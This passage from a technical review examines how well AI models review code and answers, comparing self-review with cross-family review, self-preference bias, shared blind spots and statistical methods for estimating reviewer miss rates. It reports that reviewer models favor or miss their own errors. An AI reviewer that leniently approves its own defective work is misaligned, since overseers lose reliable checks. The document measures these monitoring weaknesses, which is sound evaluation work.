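A large study with this design, *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), used medical images instead of code. Six small open-weight models answered questions about images from five medical datasets. Each model then judged the wrong answers from all six, in a fresh context and without being told which model had written them. This produced 122,364 verdicts on 20,394 wrong answers.

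Their logistic model has effects for the reviewer, the author and the dataset, and a separate own-error term for each reviewer. It also allows for hard questions and for questions that a particular reviewer finds hard, whoever answered them. All six reviewers were likelier to accept their own wrong answers:

| Reviewer model | Own-error odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 2.06–2.62 |
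| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 2.11–2.67 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 2.81–3.58 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 3.63–5.25 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 4.68–6.19 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 7.37–9.87 |

If a reviewer accepts 50% of another model's wrong answers, an odds ratio of 2.32 means it would accept 70% of its own, and an odds ratio of 8.53 means it would accept 90%. If it accepts only 5% of another model's wrong answers, the same ratios mean it would accept 11% and 31% of its own. A reviewer with a low average miss rate can therefore still miss many of its own errors.

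Jin and colleagues also asked the models to answer the questions again without seeing their original wrong answers. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer repeated the error or was compatible with it. In a stricter check of 1,503 new answers, only 8.3% were correct. We would expect this from a shared blind spot, and it suggests a reviewer can repeat the author's mistake even when it solves the task independently.

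A more specific check worked better. The model writes a second answer, then turns the disagreement between the two answers into a narrow question about the image, such as where a finding is located. A fresh session answers that question without seeing either answer, and its response determines whether the acceptance stands. With this check, the models accepted an average of 39.5% of wrong answers, compared with 58.9% under the best competing method. In code review, a similar check would be to find an input for which two programs give different outputs and work out the correct output from the requirement.

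The sizes of these odds ratios probably don't carry over to code. The models were small, about half of their verdicts on their own answers were wrong, and they had no tests to run. But the study shows that a model can be much more likely to miss its own errors, even after accounting for reviewer strength and difficulty.

### Gains across and within model families

Lu and colleagues tested far more models, on nine benchmarks that don't involve code. Verifier gain, the improvement from review, was largest when the author and reviewer came from different model families and smallest when a model reviewed itself. Models that were better at solving the tasks accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families.

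This pattern fits a shared blind spot but has other possible explanations. A strong author makes errors mostly on hard problems, so the errors in its own code are harder to catch than those in weaker models' code. It also has less room to improve, since an author that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 percentage points from any reviewer, compared with up to 50 for one that is right half the time. Averages for the three types of review therefore can't isolate an own-error effect the way the logistic model does.

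Lu and colleagues suggested that self-review also gained little because some models already check their work while solving a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% of answers by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. A model that checks as it works has already had a chance to correct the errors it can recognize, so a second look at the ones it missed may add little.

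They also compared the text of different models' solutions. The more similar the author's and reviewer's solutions were, the more wrong answers the reviewer accepted, even when the two models came from different families. Accuracy may explain part of this relationship, as with the AI judges that Goel and colleagues studied. The result is a good reason to test reviewers that solve problems differently from the author, but it doesn't prove that similarity alone causes misses.

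### Own-error excess and self-preference

Own-error excess concerns only defective code, while *self-preference* is a tendency to favor one's own output even when it is correct. Suppose that 10% of all changes are defective, and that a reviewer misses 30% of other models' defects and rejects 10% of their correct code. The table shows two ways the reviewer could be more lenient with its own code.

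| Code under review | Conditional miss rate | False rejection rate | Share of approved changes that are defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other models' code | 30% | 10% | 3.6% |
| Own code, with self-preference | 40% | 0% | 4.3% |
| Own code, with own-error excess only | 40% | 10% | 4.7% |

The self-preferring reviewer approves 10 percentage points more of its own code, whether correct or defective, so it is more lenient but just as good at telling the two apart. A reviewer with own-error excess alone becomes worse at telling them apart. A test containing only defects would give both reviewers the same 40% miss rate.

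Jin and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on 1,200 answers, half of them correct. After adjusting for differences between reviewers, authors and datasets, the models accepted their own wrong answers 17.6 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers. For correct answers, the gap was 10.5 points. The average difference between the two gaps, about 7 points, was statistically significant, but it was 26 points for Gemma-4 and near zero or negative for three of the six models. When expressed as an odds ratio and corrected for multiple tests, the difference was not significant for any individual model. Much of the effect in the first experiment may therefore have been self-preference, and the evidence for an additional weakness specific to errors is modest.

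Some self-preference is reasonable, because a strong model's work is often better. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, which found that models' preference for their own output was mostly legitimate for this reason but harmful on items the models got wrong. Those are the cases that matter most when a model reviews its own code.

### How researchers measure self-preference

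*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) used the term "self-enhancement bias" for a judge's tendency to favor its own answers, but could not determine whether its models had it, because the data were limited and it is hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) later proposed comparing a model's scores for its own answers with separate "gold" judgments of them. This avoids mistaking a deserved high score for bias, but a judge that scores every model's answers too high would still seem to favor its own.

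*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) addressed both problems with a regression much like the logistic model for misses. It predicts each score from the judge's general leniency, a human rating of the answer's quality, a self-bias term and a family-bias term for answers by related models. In a test with nine judges and 5,364 answers, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the quality justified, while Llama 3 8B scored its own lower. Claude and GPT judges also favored models from their own families. The biases were small, and all the models are now old, but the method is still useful. A crossed test of code reviewers could include the same kind of family term, as long as some of the authors and reviewers are related models.

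For code, tests can replace human ratings of quality. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, asked eight older models to judge Java and Python functions that the same models had written. They measured bias as the share of functions a judge called correct minus the share that passed the tests. Only GPT-4-turbo showed a significant bias toward its own code, and the effect size was negligible.

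That measure can be misleading because it combines misses and false rejections. In the notation used earlier, it equals d·m − (1 − d)·f, so it depends on the author's defect rate and can be zero for a reviewer that makes many errors of both kinds. The study also reported that the judges underrated human-written code, but they could not have overrated it, because every human-written function was a reference solution that had passed the tests. Researchers can avoid both problems by making separate comparisons for defective code and correct code.

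### Style and self-preference in code

*Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, September 2026) tested whether models prefer their own code when they aren't told who wrote it. A model saw two short Python solutions to the same problem, one its own, and chose the one it judged better. The model that wrote the other solution and a third model then judged the same pair. If all three choose a solution equally often, its author's choice reflects a shared opinion of the code, not self-preference.

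Only one of the four pairs of models showed a clear self-preference. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose its own solution over DeepSeek-V3's 75.2% of the time, while DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Claude's solution about 64% of the time. The gap was about the same whether both solutions passed the tests or both failed. Much of the gap arose because Claude usually preferred the solution with a docstring, a short description at the start of a function. Claude showed the same preference when it judged two other models' code.

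The researchers then normalized the code by removing comments, docstrings and type annotations, giving local variables neutral names and standardizing the formatting. The solutions passed the tests as often as before, but Claude now chose its own 47.8% of the time, compared with 48.9% for Gemini. With 184 pairs left to judge, a small preference could have gone unnoticed.

The models were also poor at recognizing their own code. When they had to classify a single solution as their own or not, their balanced accuracy was between 49% and 58%, where 50% is chance. When they had to choose between two solutions, most tended to pick the longer one as their own. The solutions averaged only 7 to 20 lines, and most of the models were small or fast versions, so stronger models might do better on longer programs.

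This study measured which of two solutions the models preferred, not how often they approved defects. A misconception about what the code should do could survive normalization because it affects the program's logic, not just its style.

In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) studied whether models resist corrections to their own work. The models had to write text that followed rules such as "use only capital letters". When a draft broke a rule, an automatic checker confirmed the error and verified that a proposed edit fixed it. The model that wrote the draft, still in its original conversation, and a model from another family then each decided whether to accept the edit.

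Across 85 drafts, the models that wrote them rejected 15.3% of the valid edits, and the other models rejected 20.4%. The difference of −5.1 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from −12.9 to +2.7, so there is no sign that models defended their own drafts, though a small effect in either direction is possible. The models tested were mid-tier. Judging a proposed fix is also easier than judging a program with an unknown defect, so a reviewer may accept a correction to an error it could not have found itself.

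The results for individual models show why one comparison reviewer per draft isn't enough. The four author models had similar rejection rates, from 13.7% to 17.5%, but the comparison models' rates ranged from 8.8% to 43.6%. Llama 3.3 70B seemed much more open to corrections than other models, with a gap of −28.2 points, mainly because strict models had judged its drafts. Guey and Bougault recommended having every other model judge each draft, as in the crossed design.

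### Hiding the author and normalizing style

A team can easily hide the author's name, for example by removing lines in the pull request that credit a model. This prevents a reviewer from relying on a model's reputation, but it is unlikely to eliminate own-error excess by itself. The reviewers in the medical study didn't know who had written the answers, and they still accepted more of their own wrong ones.

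Normalizing style goes further but doesn't make code anonymous. In Barkhordar and Thapa's study, a simple trained classifier could still identify the author of most normalized pairs, well above chance. Normalization also removes comments, which may be the reviewer's only source for a requirement.

Normalization is therefore more useful as an experiment than as a routine step before review. A team can run the crossed test once on the original code and once on a normalized copy, giving the reviewers the full requirement both times. If the own-error odds ratio falls to about 1 on the normalized copy, the reviewer was probably responding to familiar style. If it stays high, the cause is more likely how the model understands the task, and using a different reviewer or an independent test is a better remedy than normalizing the code further.

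## Experiments with same-model and cross-model code review

Two experiments from 2026 compared same-model and cross-family review by having the author model and models from other families review the same work. In one, the reviewers corrected programs that the author models had tried to write correctly. In the other, the reviewers searched for planted errors. The counts from both experiments are detailed enough to estimate how much the reviewers' failures overlap, but neither experiment measured a conditional miss rate for natural defects.

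### Repairs to each other's programs

Xiang and colleagues gave 116 programming-contest problems of medium and high difficulty to Claude Opus 4.7 and to GPT-5.5, which ran in OpenAI's Codex. Each model drafted a solution to every problem, then reviewed both models' drafts. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but could not run the code. It had to return a complete program, either the unchanged draft or a corrected version. The program counted as correct if it passed hidden tests.

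| Author | Reviewer | Failing drafts repaired | Correct drafts broken | Correct programs at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | None | – | – | 83 (71.6%) |
| Codex | Codex | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 98 (84.5%) |
| Codex | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 104 (89.7%) |
| Claude | None | – | – | 106 (91.4%) |
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 106 (91.4%) |
| Claude | Codex | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 96 (82.8%) |

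Both reviewers significantly improved Codex's drafts. Claude's review of its own drafts changed nothing on balance, and Codex's review made Claude's drafts significantly worse.

Both reviewers repaired a smaller share of Claude's failing drafts than of Codex's. Claude repaired 30% of its own and 79% of Codex's, while Codex repaired 30% of Claude's and 64% of its own. Claude's few failures were probably on the hardest problems, where either reviewer would struggle, so the gap in Claude's rates need not mean it has a severe blind spot for its own errors. The calculation for a crossed design separates the effect of who wrote the draft from the effect of reviewing one's own work. The odds that a failing draft stayed unrepaired were about 6 times as high for Claude's drafts as for Codex's, and about 1.5 times as high when the reviewer was also the author. The 95% confidence interval for the second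 figure runs from roughly 0.5 to 4.4, so the data are consistent both with reviewers being much worse at repairing their own errors and with no difference at all.

The main problem is that all the evidence about Claude's own errors comes from ten drafts. A repair rate of 3 in 10 has a 95% confidence interval from 7% to 65%. Even if one reviewer repaired every draft that the other did, it would have had to repair at least six more for a paired test to show a significant difference between them.

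The totals do not show whether the reviewers repaired the same three drafts. Xiang and colleagues reported that 12 of Claude's programs ended up correct only under Claude's review and two only under Codex's. Combined with the counts in the table, this means that the reviewers had one, two or three repaired drafts in common. They therefore both failed on five, six or seven of the ten, compared with 4.9 expected if their failures were independent. The phi coefficient, the correlation between their failures, would be 0.05, 0.52 or 1, so the failures could be nearly independent or fall on exactly the same drafts.

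### Why an unrepaired draft is not always a miss

A reviewer can notice a defect but fail to fix it. When Cuadron and Gupta told coding agents that their work had failed verification, without saying why, the agents repaired only a third to a half of the failures in one round. Reviewers in Xiang and colleagues' experiment might therefore have flagged some of the drafts that stayed wrong if they could have rejected drafts without fixing them.

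A reviewer can also repair a draft without finding the error, by discarding the draft and solving the problem itself. Claude failed only ten problems as an author, so it must have solved at least 23 of the 33 that Codex failed. If Claude had ignored Codex's drafts and submitted its own programs, 106 would have been correct, two more than after its review. Its 26 repairs may reflect its skill as an author more than its skill as a reviewer.

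Codex's 21 repairs of its own drafts are more informative, because they can't be due to a stronger reviewer. They are hard to reconcile with the claim that a model can't detect its own errors. But some may only reflect the benefit of a second attempt, since the experiment never had Codex solve the problem again without seeing its draft. Others may have little to do with programming errors. In one case that Xiang and colleagues examined, Claude repaired a Codex draft by removing formatting marks that kept the tests from reading the program.

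Xiang and colleagues suggested that Claude gained nothing from reviewing itself because it had already checked its work while writing. Claude took an average of 86 seconds per draft, compared with 39 for Codex. Lu and colleagues proposed the same explanation for the small gains from self-review in their study. If this explanation is right, same-model review adds less when the author model works more carefully the first time, so raising that model's effort setting may make the review less useful.

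Correct drafts that a reviewer broke are a rough stand-in for false rejections. Claude broke 2.8% of its own correct drafts, while Codex broke 12.3% of Claude's. On Codex's correct drafts, Codex broke 7.2% and Claude broke 6.0%. By the same crossed calculation, a reviewer's odds of breaking a correct draft were about half as high when the draft was its own (interval for the odds ratio, 0.2 to 1.2). Together with the results for unrepaired drafts, this suggests self-preference rather than a blind spot, but the estimates are too uncertain to establish it.

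The prompt probably contributed to the damage. It included instructions to look for inefficiencies as well as bugs, but no separate step for deciding whether to intervene. In one case, Claude had written a working program for a problem about medians, and Codex replaced it with one that used a different data structure and failed. A reviewer that can only approve or flag code can't break a working program, although it might have rejected this one.

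### Planted errors that two reviewers found or missed

Song's experiment comes closer to measuring misses, because the reviewers had to report errors instead of rewriting the work. It reused the 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 and the 150 planted errors from Song's study of fresh-context review. In 900 review sessions, Song compared Claude in several set-ups with GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller, cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash.

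The most useful comparison is between Claude in a fresh session and GPT-5.4 with the same prompt. Both saw only the finished work. In the first run, their results on the 150 errors were:

| | GPT-5.4 finds | GPT-5.4 misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude finds** | 35 | 21 | 56 |
| **Claude misses** | 29 | 65 | 94 |
| **Total** | 64 | 86 | 150 |

Claude's and GPT-5.4's misses were clearly related, even though the models come from different companies. Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. If the reviewers were independent, about 24 errors would be found by both (56 × 64 / 150) and about 54 would be missed by both. The actual counts were 35 and 65, which gives a phi of about 0.31. GPT-5.4 missed 69% of the errors that Claude missed, but only 38% of those that Claude found.

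Part of this overlap occurs because some kinds of error are hard for both models. Over all runs, Claude found 48% of factual errors but only 19% of missing functions, and GPT-5.4, when it also saw the original request, found 58% and 21%. If we use the average detection rates for each of the five error types, the expected number of errors that both reviewers find rises from 24 to about 27. Error type therefore explains roughly 3 of the 11 additional shared finds. Some errors within each type are probably also harder than others, so the remaining overlap isn't proof of a shared blind spot.

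Capture–recapture would have badly underestimated the number of errors. The formula gives 56 × 64 / 35, or about 102 errors in total, which suggests that 17 remained after the two reviews, but 65 actually did. Even a moderate correlation of 0.31 caused the formula to miss about three-quarters of the remaining errors.

Song also compared how much the findings of two reviews overlapped when the same model wrote both and when different models did. The comparison used the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of errors both reviews found divided by the number that at least one of them found.

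| Pair of reviews | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Claude and Claude, both in fresh sessions | 52% |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 | 59% |
| Claude in a fresh session and in the original session | 60% |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 46% |
| Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37% |

In this table, GPT-5.4 and Gemini also saw the original request. A fresh session hardly changed which errors Claude found, whereas a different model found a somewhat different set. The difference is modest, and Song did not test it for statistical significance. Reviewers that find different numbers of errors also tend to overlap less, regardless of which kinds of errors they are prone to miss.

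### Limits of the planted-error experiment

According to Song's records, Claude Opus 4.6 both wrote the original work and planted the errors. The experiment therefore can't show whether Claude misses errors it makes by accident, and it may make Claude look better at reviewing its own work than it is. Because Claude was the only author, the experiment also can't separate the effect of a model reviewing its own work from how good that model is at reviewing in general.

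The automatic scoring may have affected the overlap too. A finding on the right line counted as a match even if it described something else, and nobody checked a sample of the matches by hand. Part of the score also depended on keywords shared with the answer key. The work and the answer key were in Korean, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the first run were in English and most of the others were in Korean, so the scoring may have missed some of Claude's correct findings.

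The records of Claude's reviews are also less reliable than the rest. They are transcriptions made by another Claude session, without the raw model output, and Song described them as unverified. GPT-5.4 ran in a tool that could read files in its working directory, but the records don't show which directory that was. None of GPT-5.4's findings mentioned the answer key, but that doesn't prove it had no access to the key.

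Finally, Claude's first run was unusually good. It found 56 errors in that run and 37 and 29 in the other two, so the phi of 0.31 could easily have been different with another pair of runs. It is reasonable to conclude that the two models' misses overlap more than chance predicts but far from completely. The exact figure shouldn't be used for another pair of models.

### Where self-review held its own

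On the ten Python programs, Claude in a fresh session had an F1 score of 40.7%, higher than every reviewer from another family. GPT-5.4 scored 37.2% with the original request and 29.8% without it. GPT-5.4 did better than Claude on documents, scoring 42.1% with the request and 40.7% without it, while Claude scored 24.5%. Song suggested that Claude might understand its own way of programming better than a model from another family does.

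Claude had the higher F1 on code even though it missed 63.3% of the errors, slightly more than the 60.0% that GPT-5.4 missed when it had the request. Claude's F1 was higher because 46.9% of its findings matched a planted error, compared with 35.6% for GPT-5.4. Some of the unmatched findings may have been real defects that nobody planted. The Python programs had only 50 errors, so the result is weak evidence that self-review of code is better, though it is a good reason not to assume that it is worse.

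Outside reviewers also raise some false alarms that the author model might not. Song attributed 9.4% of the unmatched findings from other models to the reviewer's training. Most of these findings claimed that a feature or tool specific to Claude didn't exist. The percentage is approximate because the classification relied on keywords.

*Coding Triangle* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence in the other direction. DeepSeek-V3 judged solutions to problems from AtCoder, a programming-contest site. It was more likely to judge its own solutions correct than those of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from another company. The comparison combined correct and wrong solutions, so this might reflect self-preference, an own-error excess or a real difference in quality.

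DeepSeek-V3's accuracy in judging its own solutions fell as problems became harder but rose again on the hardest ones. Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign that the model recognizes its own mistakes. A simpler explanation is that a model that solves very few of the hardest problems can be highly accurate by rejecting nearly every solution, even if it can't tell which are right. Reporting miss and false rejection rates separately would show which explanation is correct.

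### Reviews in real projects

Contest problems state their requirements completely and fit in one file. Cuadron and Gupta ran a much larger crossed experiment on changes to 140 open-source Python projects. Ten models acted as both authors and reviewers. For each author, the researchers chose 109 implementations that failed hidden tests and paired each with a correct implementation that the same author wrote for the same request. Every reviewer judged all 2,180 implementations and could write and run its own tests.

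Pairing the implementations this way is a strong design because both have the same author and the same request, so a reviewer can't do well by rejecting hard requests or code from weak authors.

The reviewers were barely better than chance. Four Claude models, two GLM models and Kimi K3 approved 77–95% of the wrong implementations. Three GPT models were stricter but rejected 41–58% of the correct ones. No reviewer scored above 0.15 on 1 − m − f, where m is the share of wrong implementations approved, f is the share of correct ones rejected, and zero is chance level. The reviewers distinguished the wrong implementation from the correct one in only 4–19% of the pairs.

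Even at the top of that range, an approval adds little assurance. If 10% of changes are defective, a reviewer with a miss rate of 35% and a false rejection rate of 50% lowers the share of approved changes that are defective to 7.2%. A lenient reviewer with a miss rate of 77% and a false rejection rate of 8% lowers it to 8.5%.

Self-review can't be the main reason for these results, because only a tenth of the implementations each reviewer judged were its own. The most lenient reviewer also had little room to approve its own errors more often, since a model that approves 95% of wrong code on average can approve at most about 6 percentage points more of its own than of other models'. Choosing a reviewer from another family would do little good if that reviewer also approves nearly everything.

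The contrast with Xiang and colleagues' results probably has to do with the kind of defect. In Cuadron and Gupta's projects, the agents often broke existing behavior that the request didn't mention. A reviewer that only compares the change with the request can miss this. The agents had also tested the wrong implementations before submitting them as finished, so they may already have removed the most obvious errors.

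A much smaller study found no benefit from cross-family review. In *Autonomous Code Review*, Shakhabov (2026) had GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 review each other's patches for 12 GitHub issues. After each review, the model that wrote the patch decided which comments to act on. In 36 of the 40 runs that finished, the patch failed the hidden tests both before and after review. In the other four, it passed both times.

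This is weak evidence about independence, since there was no same-model review for comparison. The reviewer also had only one turn and no tools. For nine of the 12 issues, the models saw only the title, and none of the runs on those issues passed. The most likely explanation is that neither the author nor the reviewer had the requirement, and switching to a different model can't fix that.

### Technical failures that look like blind spots

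A reviewer that reports no problems may have missed the defect or may never have received the code. In *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents*, Xu and Chen (2026) tested their own review software with simulated reviewers. An earlier version of the software recorded a completed review even when the reviewer received only 1% of the text, as long as it returned a plausible verdict. An experiment on missed errors would count every such case as a miss by the reviewer.

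These failures can create a large difference between model families if they affect one model more than another. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), one model wrote tests and another tried to catch the mutants that those tests missed. An early analysis found a highly significant effect of using a second model from a different line (p ≈ 10⁻⁶⁵), but the effect came from a limit on output length that cut off the more verbose model. After the researchers corrected this, they found no significant effect of the second model's line.

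Song's data had a milder form of the problem. Fourteen reviews by outside models had crashed, timed out or returned unreadable output, and the original scoring counted them as reviews that found nothing. Eight of these came from Gemini 2.5 Flash in a single set-up. Excluding the failed reviews raised its F1 score in that set-up from 24.6% to 27.0%, about the same as Claude's score in the original session.

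Variation between runs can also be mistaken for a difference between models. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, two runs of the same design scored 15 and 20 out of 24.

Xu and Chen's comparison of real models has a different weakness. They had Claude and Codex review each other's answers to questions about a codebase. A judge found that 6 of Codex's 10 reviews raised an important problem, compared with 2 of Claude's 10. Claude's answers may have contained more errors to find, so the result doesn't show that Codex was the better reviewer. The two sets of tasks also differed, and a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in six.

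### A different model or a stronger one

In Song's first run, one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%). The gain of 14 percentage points is statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.7 to 22.0. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the total by only two errors.

Most of the gain might have come from GPT-5.4 being the stronger reviewer. On the 29 pieces of work that allowed the comparison, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52.4% of the errors, and one review by each model found 56.6%. The difference of 4.1 points was not significant. Replacing both Claude reviews with GPT-5.4 reviews would therefore have achieved about 10 of the 14 points without mixing models.

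The other reviewers' results support this reading. With the same prompt, GPT-5.4 found an average of 39.8% of the errors, Gemini 2.5 Pro 29.3%, Claude (the author model) 27.1% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 23.9%. The other three models all come from a different family than Claude, but only GPT-5.4 was clearly ahead of it, and Flash found fewer errors.

Song also tested whether mixing models helps on ReaLMistake, a public collection of errors that GPT-4 and Llama 2 made on non-coding tasks. A mixed pair of reviewers found only 0.5 points more errors than two reviews by the author model (interval −1.2 to 2.2). The models are old, but the result is still relevant because the errors were natural rather than planted. It suggests that the 14-point gain may not carry over to an author's real mistakes.

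A difference in the models' ability can also explain Xiang and colleagues' results. The model that wrote better programs improved the other's work when it reviewed it, while the weaker model's reviews did damage. If a different point of view were the main benefit, Codex should have repaired more of Claude's failures than Claude did. It repaired the same number, although ten drafts are too few to rule out a difference. Xiang and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't separate the effect of the direction of review from that of the gap in ability.

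The effort setting can matter more than the choice between models in the same family. In the study by Shen and colleagues, high effort cut Claude Opus 5.5's miss rate by 22 percentage points without adding any false rejections, while the miss rates of Opus, Sonnet and Haiku at high effort were within 6 points of each other. A comparison between families can therefore be misleading if one reviewer uses more effort than the other. Setting both to "high" may not fix this, since "high" can mean different amounts of effort for different companies' models.

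An experiment to isolate the benefit of a reviewer from a different model family would need two reviewers that are equally good at finding defects in other authors' code, one of which is the author model itself. Neither Xiang and colleagues nor Song had such a pair. Until someone tests such a pair on natural defects, the evidence favors choosing the reviewer that performs best on the author's code over choosing one because it comes from another company.

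Better evidence for the reviewer may help more than either change. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested six reviewers on the work of three coding agents and found that larger reviewers were not consistently better. When the reviewers received the results of the official tests, five of the six caught more defects and rejected fewer correct patches, and two classified all 122 patches in the final evaluation correctly. The official tests don't exist in ordinary use, so these results are an upper limit. When the reviewers instead received unchecked structured evidence, they caught more defects but also rejected more correct patches.

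## How an organization can estimate the miss rate for its own pair of models

An organization has to measure the conditional miss rate for its own author and reviewer, because published rates come from other models, prompts and code. Running the reviews is cheap. Shen and colleagues paid $23.30 for 270 reviews by Claude Opus 5.5, about 9 cents each, and $1.23 for 270 by Claude Haiku 5.5. Most of the effort goes into collecting enough defects and confirming that they are real.

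### The procedure

1. Record the set-up as it runs in production: the versions of both models, their effort settings, the prompts, the tools and the checks that run before review. Test that set-up, not a special one for the experiment. In Farrag's study, asking for an explanation and a fix raised false rejections by 2.6 percentage points for GPT-6 Luna and by 8.3 for Qwen 3.8 Flash, so a different prompt could change which of two reviewers looks better.

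2. Define defects and severity levels before anyone sees a review. Shen and colleagues checked all 90 of their labels against seven written rules and changed 11. Seven "wrong" patches became correct because the failing test demanded something the bug report never specified, such as the name of a helper function. Rechecking only the labels that a reviewer disputed would have been a mistake, since any correction would then have improved that reviewer's score.

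3. Collect the author model's natural defects from the organization's own tasks. The developer paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, replays past changes from a production codebase with current models and grades the results with the tests from the original fix. An organization can do the same, keeping the failures that pass its ordinary checks. It should remove the later project history and block internet access, so that neither model can look up the real solution. It can add defective changes from live work if it saved them before the review.

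4. Add seeded bugs for severe types that are too rare to collect, such as missing permission checks. Report them separately from the natural defects. Mechanical mutants are often easier to catch than real errors, so someone who knows the codebase should write these bugs.

5. Include about as many correct changes as defective ones, by the same author model and preferably for the same tasks.

6. Give every item to the current reviewer and at least one alternative, in fresh sessions and random order. Decide beforehand how to count a review that crashes. If the production system blocks a change until it gets a verdict, a crash isn't a miss, but it should still appear in the results as a failure.

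7. Hide the reviewer's name from whoever decides if a finding describes the known defect. To keep the scoring of false alarms fair, Shen and colleagues mixed 27 of them with 27 rejections of wrong patches, so the judges couldn't tell which were which. Those judges were AI models and no person validated their decisions, so an organization that copies this method should also check a sample by hand.

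8. Report the number of defects, the number of misses and a confidence interval for each defect type and severity level, with the false rejection rate beside them.

An organization can choose between its current reviewer and an alternative by testing both on defects from its author model. To measure own-error excess, a model's extra tendency to miss its own errors, it would also need defects from other authors.

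### How many defects are enough

If the reviewer misses 30 of 100 defects, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate runs from about 21% to 40%. With 120 misses in 400, it would run from about 25% to 35%, so halving the width takes four times as many defects.

Whether 100 defects are enough depends on what the organization needs to decide. Suppose 10% of incoming changes are defective and the reviewer rejects 10% of correct ones. By Bayes' theorem, 2.5% of approved changes would be defective if the miss rate were 21%, and 4.7% if it were 40%. An approval would therefore lower the chance that a change is defective by between 5.3 and 7.5 percentage points. That range is precise enough to show that the review helps, but not to show that fewer than 3% of approved changes are defective.

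A test with no misses also leaves some uncertainty. A reviewer with a true miss rate of 5% would catch 60 defects in a row with probability 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. A test of 60 defects with no misses is therefore still consistent with a miss rate of up to about 5%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of defects, so ruling out a miss rate above 1% takes about 300 defects without a miss.

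These calculations assume that the reviewer's verdicts on different defects are independent. Suppose the 100 defects come from 25 tasks that the author model failed four times each, and verdicts on defects from the same task have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the estimate is then 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 times as large, so the 100 defects provide as much information as 40 independent ones. The interval widens to about 17% to 47%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for such clustered data.

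Ignoring the clusters can produce a false discovery. *We Fixed the Scorer First* tested versions of a review pipeline three times on each of eight cases. One version found the planted defect in 22 of 24 runs and another in 14 of 24, a significant difference if the runs are treated as independent (p = 0.017). But in 21 of the 32 combinations of case and pipeline, all three runs gave the same result. When the analysis treated the case as the unit, p rose to 0.0625. The paper estimates that a convincing comparison would need 12 to 25 cases, and that more repeats of the same eight wouldn't help.

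### Comparing two reviewers on the same defects

Suppose one reviewer misses 30% of defects and another misses 40%. If each reviewer gets its own sample, the organization needs about 356 defects per reviewer, or 712 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. The number is large partly because either reviewer may receive harder defects by chance.

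Giving both reviewers the same defects removes that source of luck. As in the crossed design, the comparison depends on the defects that exactly one reviewer misses. If s is the share of such defects and δ is the difference between the miss rates, the number of defects needed is approximately:

n = (1.96·√s + 0.84·√(s − δ²))² / δ²

| Share of defects that exactly one reviewer misses | Defects needed in total |
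|---|---|
| 46% (the reviewers' misses are independent) | 359 |
| 30% | 234 |
| 20% | 155 |

Testing both reviewers on the same defects, instead of separate sets, halves the number of defects the organization has to collect, even if the reviewers' misses are independent. It saves more when the same defects are hard for both reviewers, which is usually the case, and saves less only if each reviewer tends to catch what the other misses. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, can estimate by simulation how many defects are needed when the same ones are hard for both models.

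If an organization tests many reviewers and picks the one with the lowest measured miss rate, that measurement tends to be too low. For example, if eight reviewers all have a true miss rate of 30% and their results on 100 defects are independent, the lowest measured rate will average about 23%. The organization should measure the chosen reviewer again on new defects before quoting its miss rate.

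### When the test mix differs from production

A test set with many seeded bugs rarely has the same mix of defects as ordinary work. Suppose an organization gets these results:

| Defect type | Misses in the test | Miss rate (95% interval) | Share of the author's real defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong logic | 12 of 60 | 20% (11–32%) | 50% |
| Misread requirement | 20 of 40 | 50% (34–66%) | 45% |
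| Missing permission check (seeded) | 0 of 60 | 0% (up to 5%) | 5% |

The reviewer missed 32 of the 160 test defects, or 20%. Weighting each defect type's miss rate by that type's share of the author's real defects gives 0.50 × 20% + 0.45 × 50% + 0.05 × 0%, or 32.5%. The 95% interval is wide, from about 24% to 41%, mostly because the test had only 40 misread requirements. Collecting more of those is the most efficient way to improve the estimate, while adding more seeded permission bugs would hardly change it.

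The weights are uncertain too. The miss rate is 29.5% if misread requirements make up 35% of the defects and wrong logic 60%, but 35.5% if the shares are 55% and 40%.

The shares have to describe all the defects that reach the reviewer, so they can't come from a list of production incidents, which contains only defects that the reviewer missed. In this example, misread requirements make up 69% of the missed defects. Using the shares of missed defects as weights would give a miss rate of about 41% instead of 32.5%.

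### Auditing approved changes

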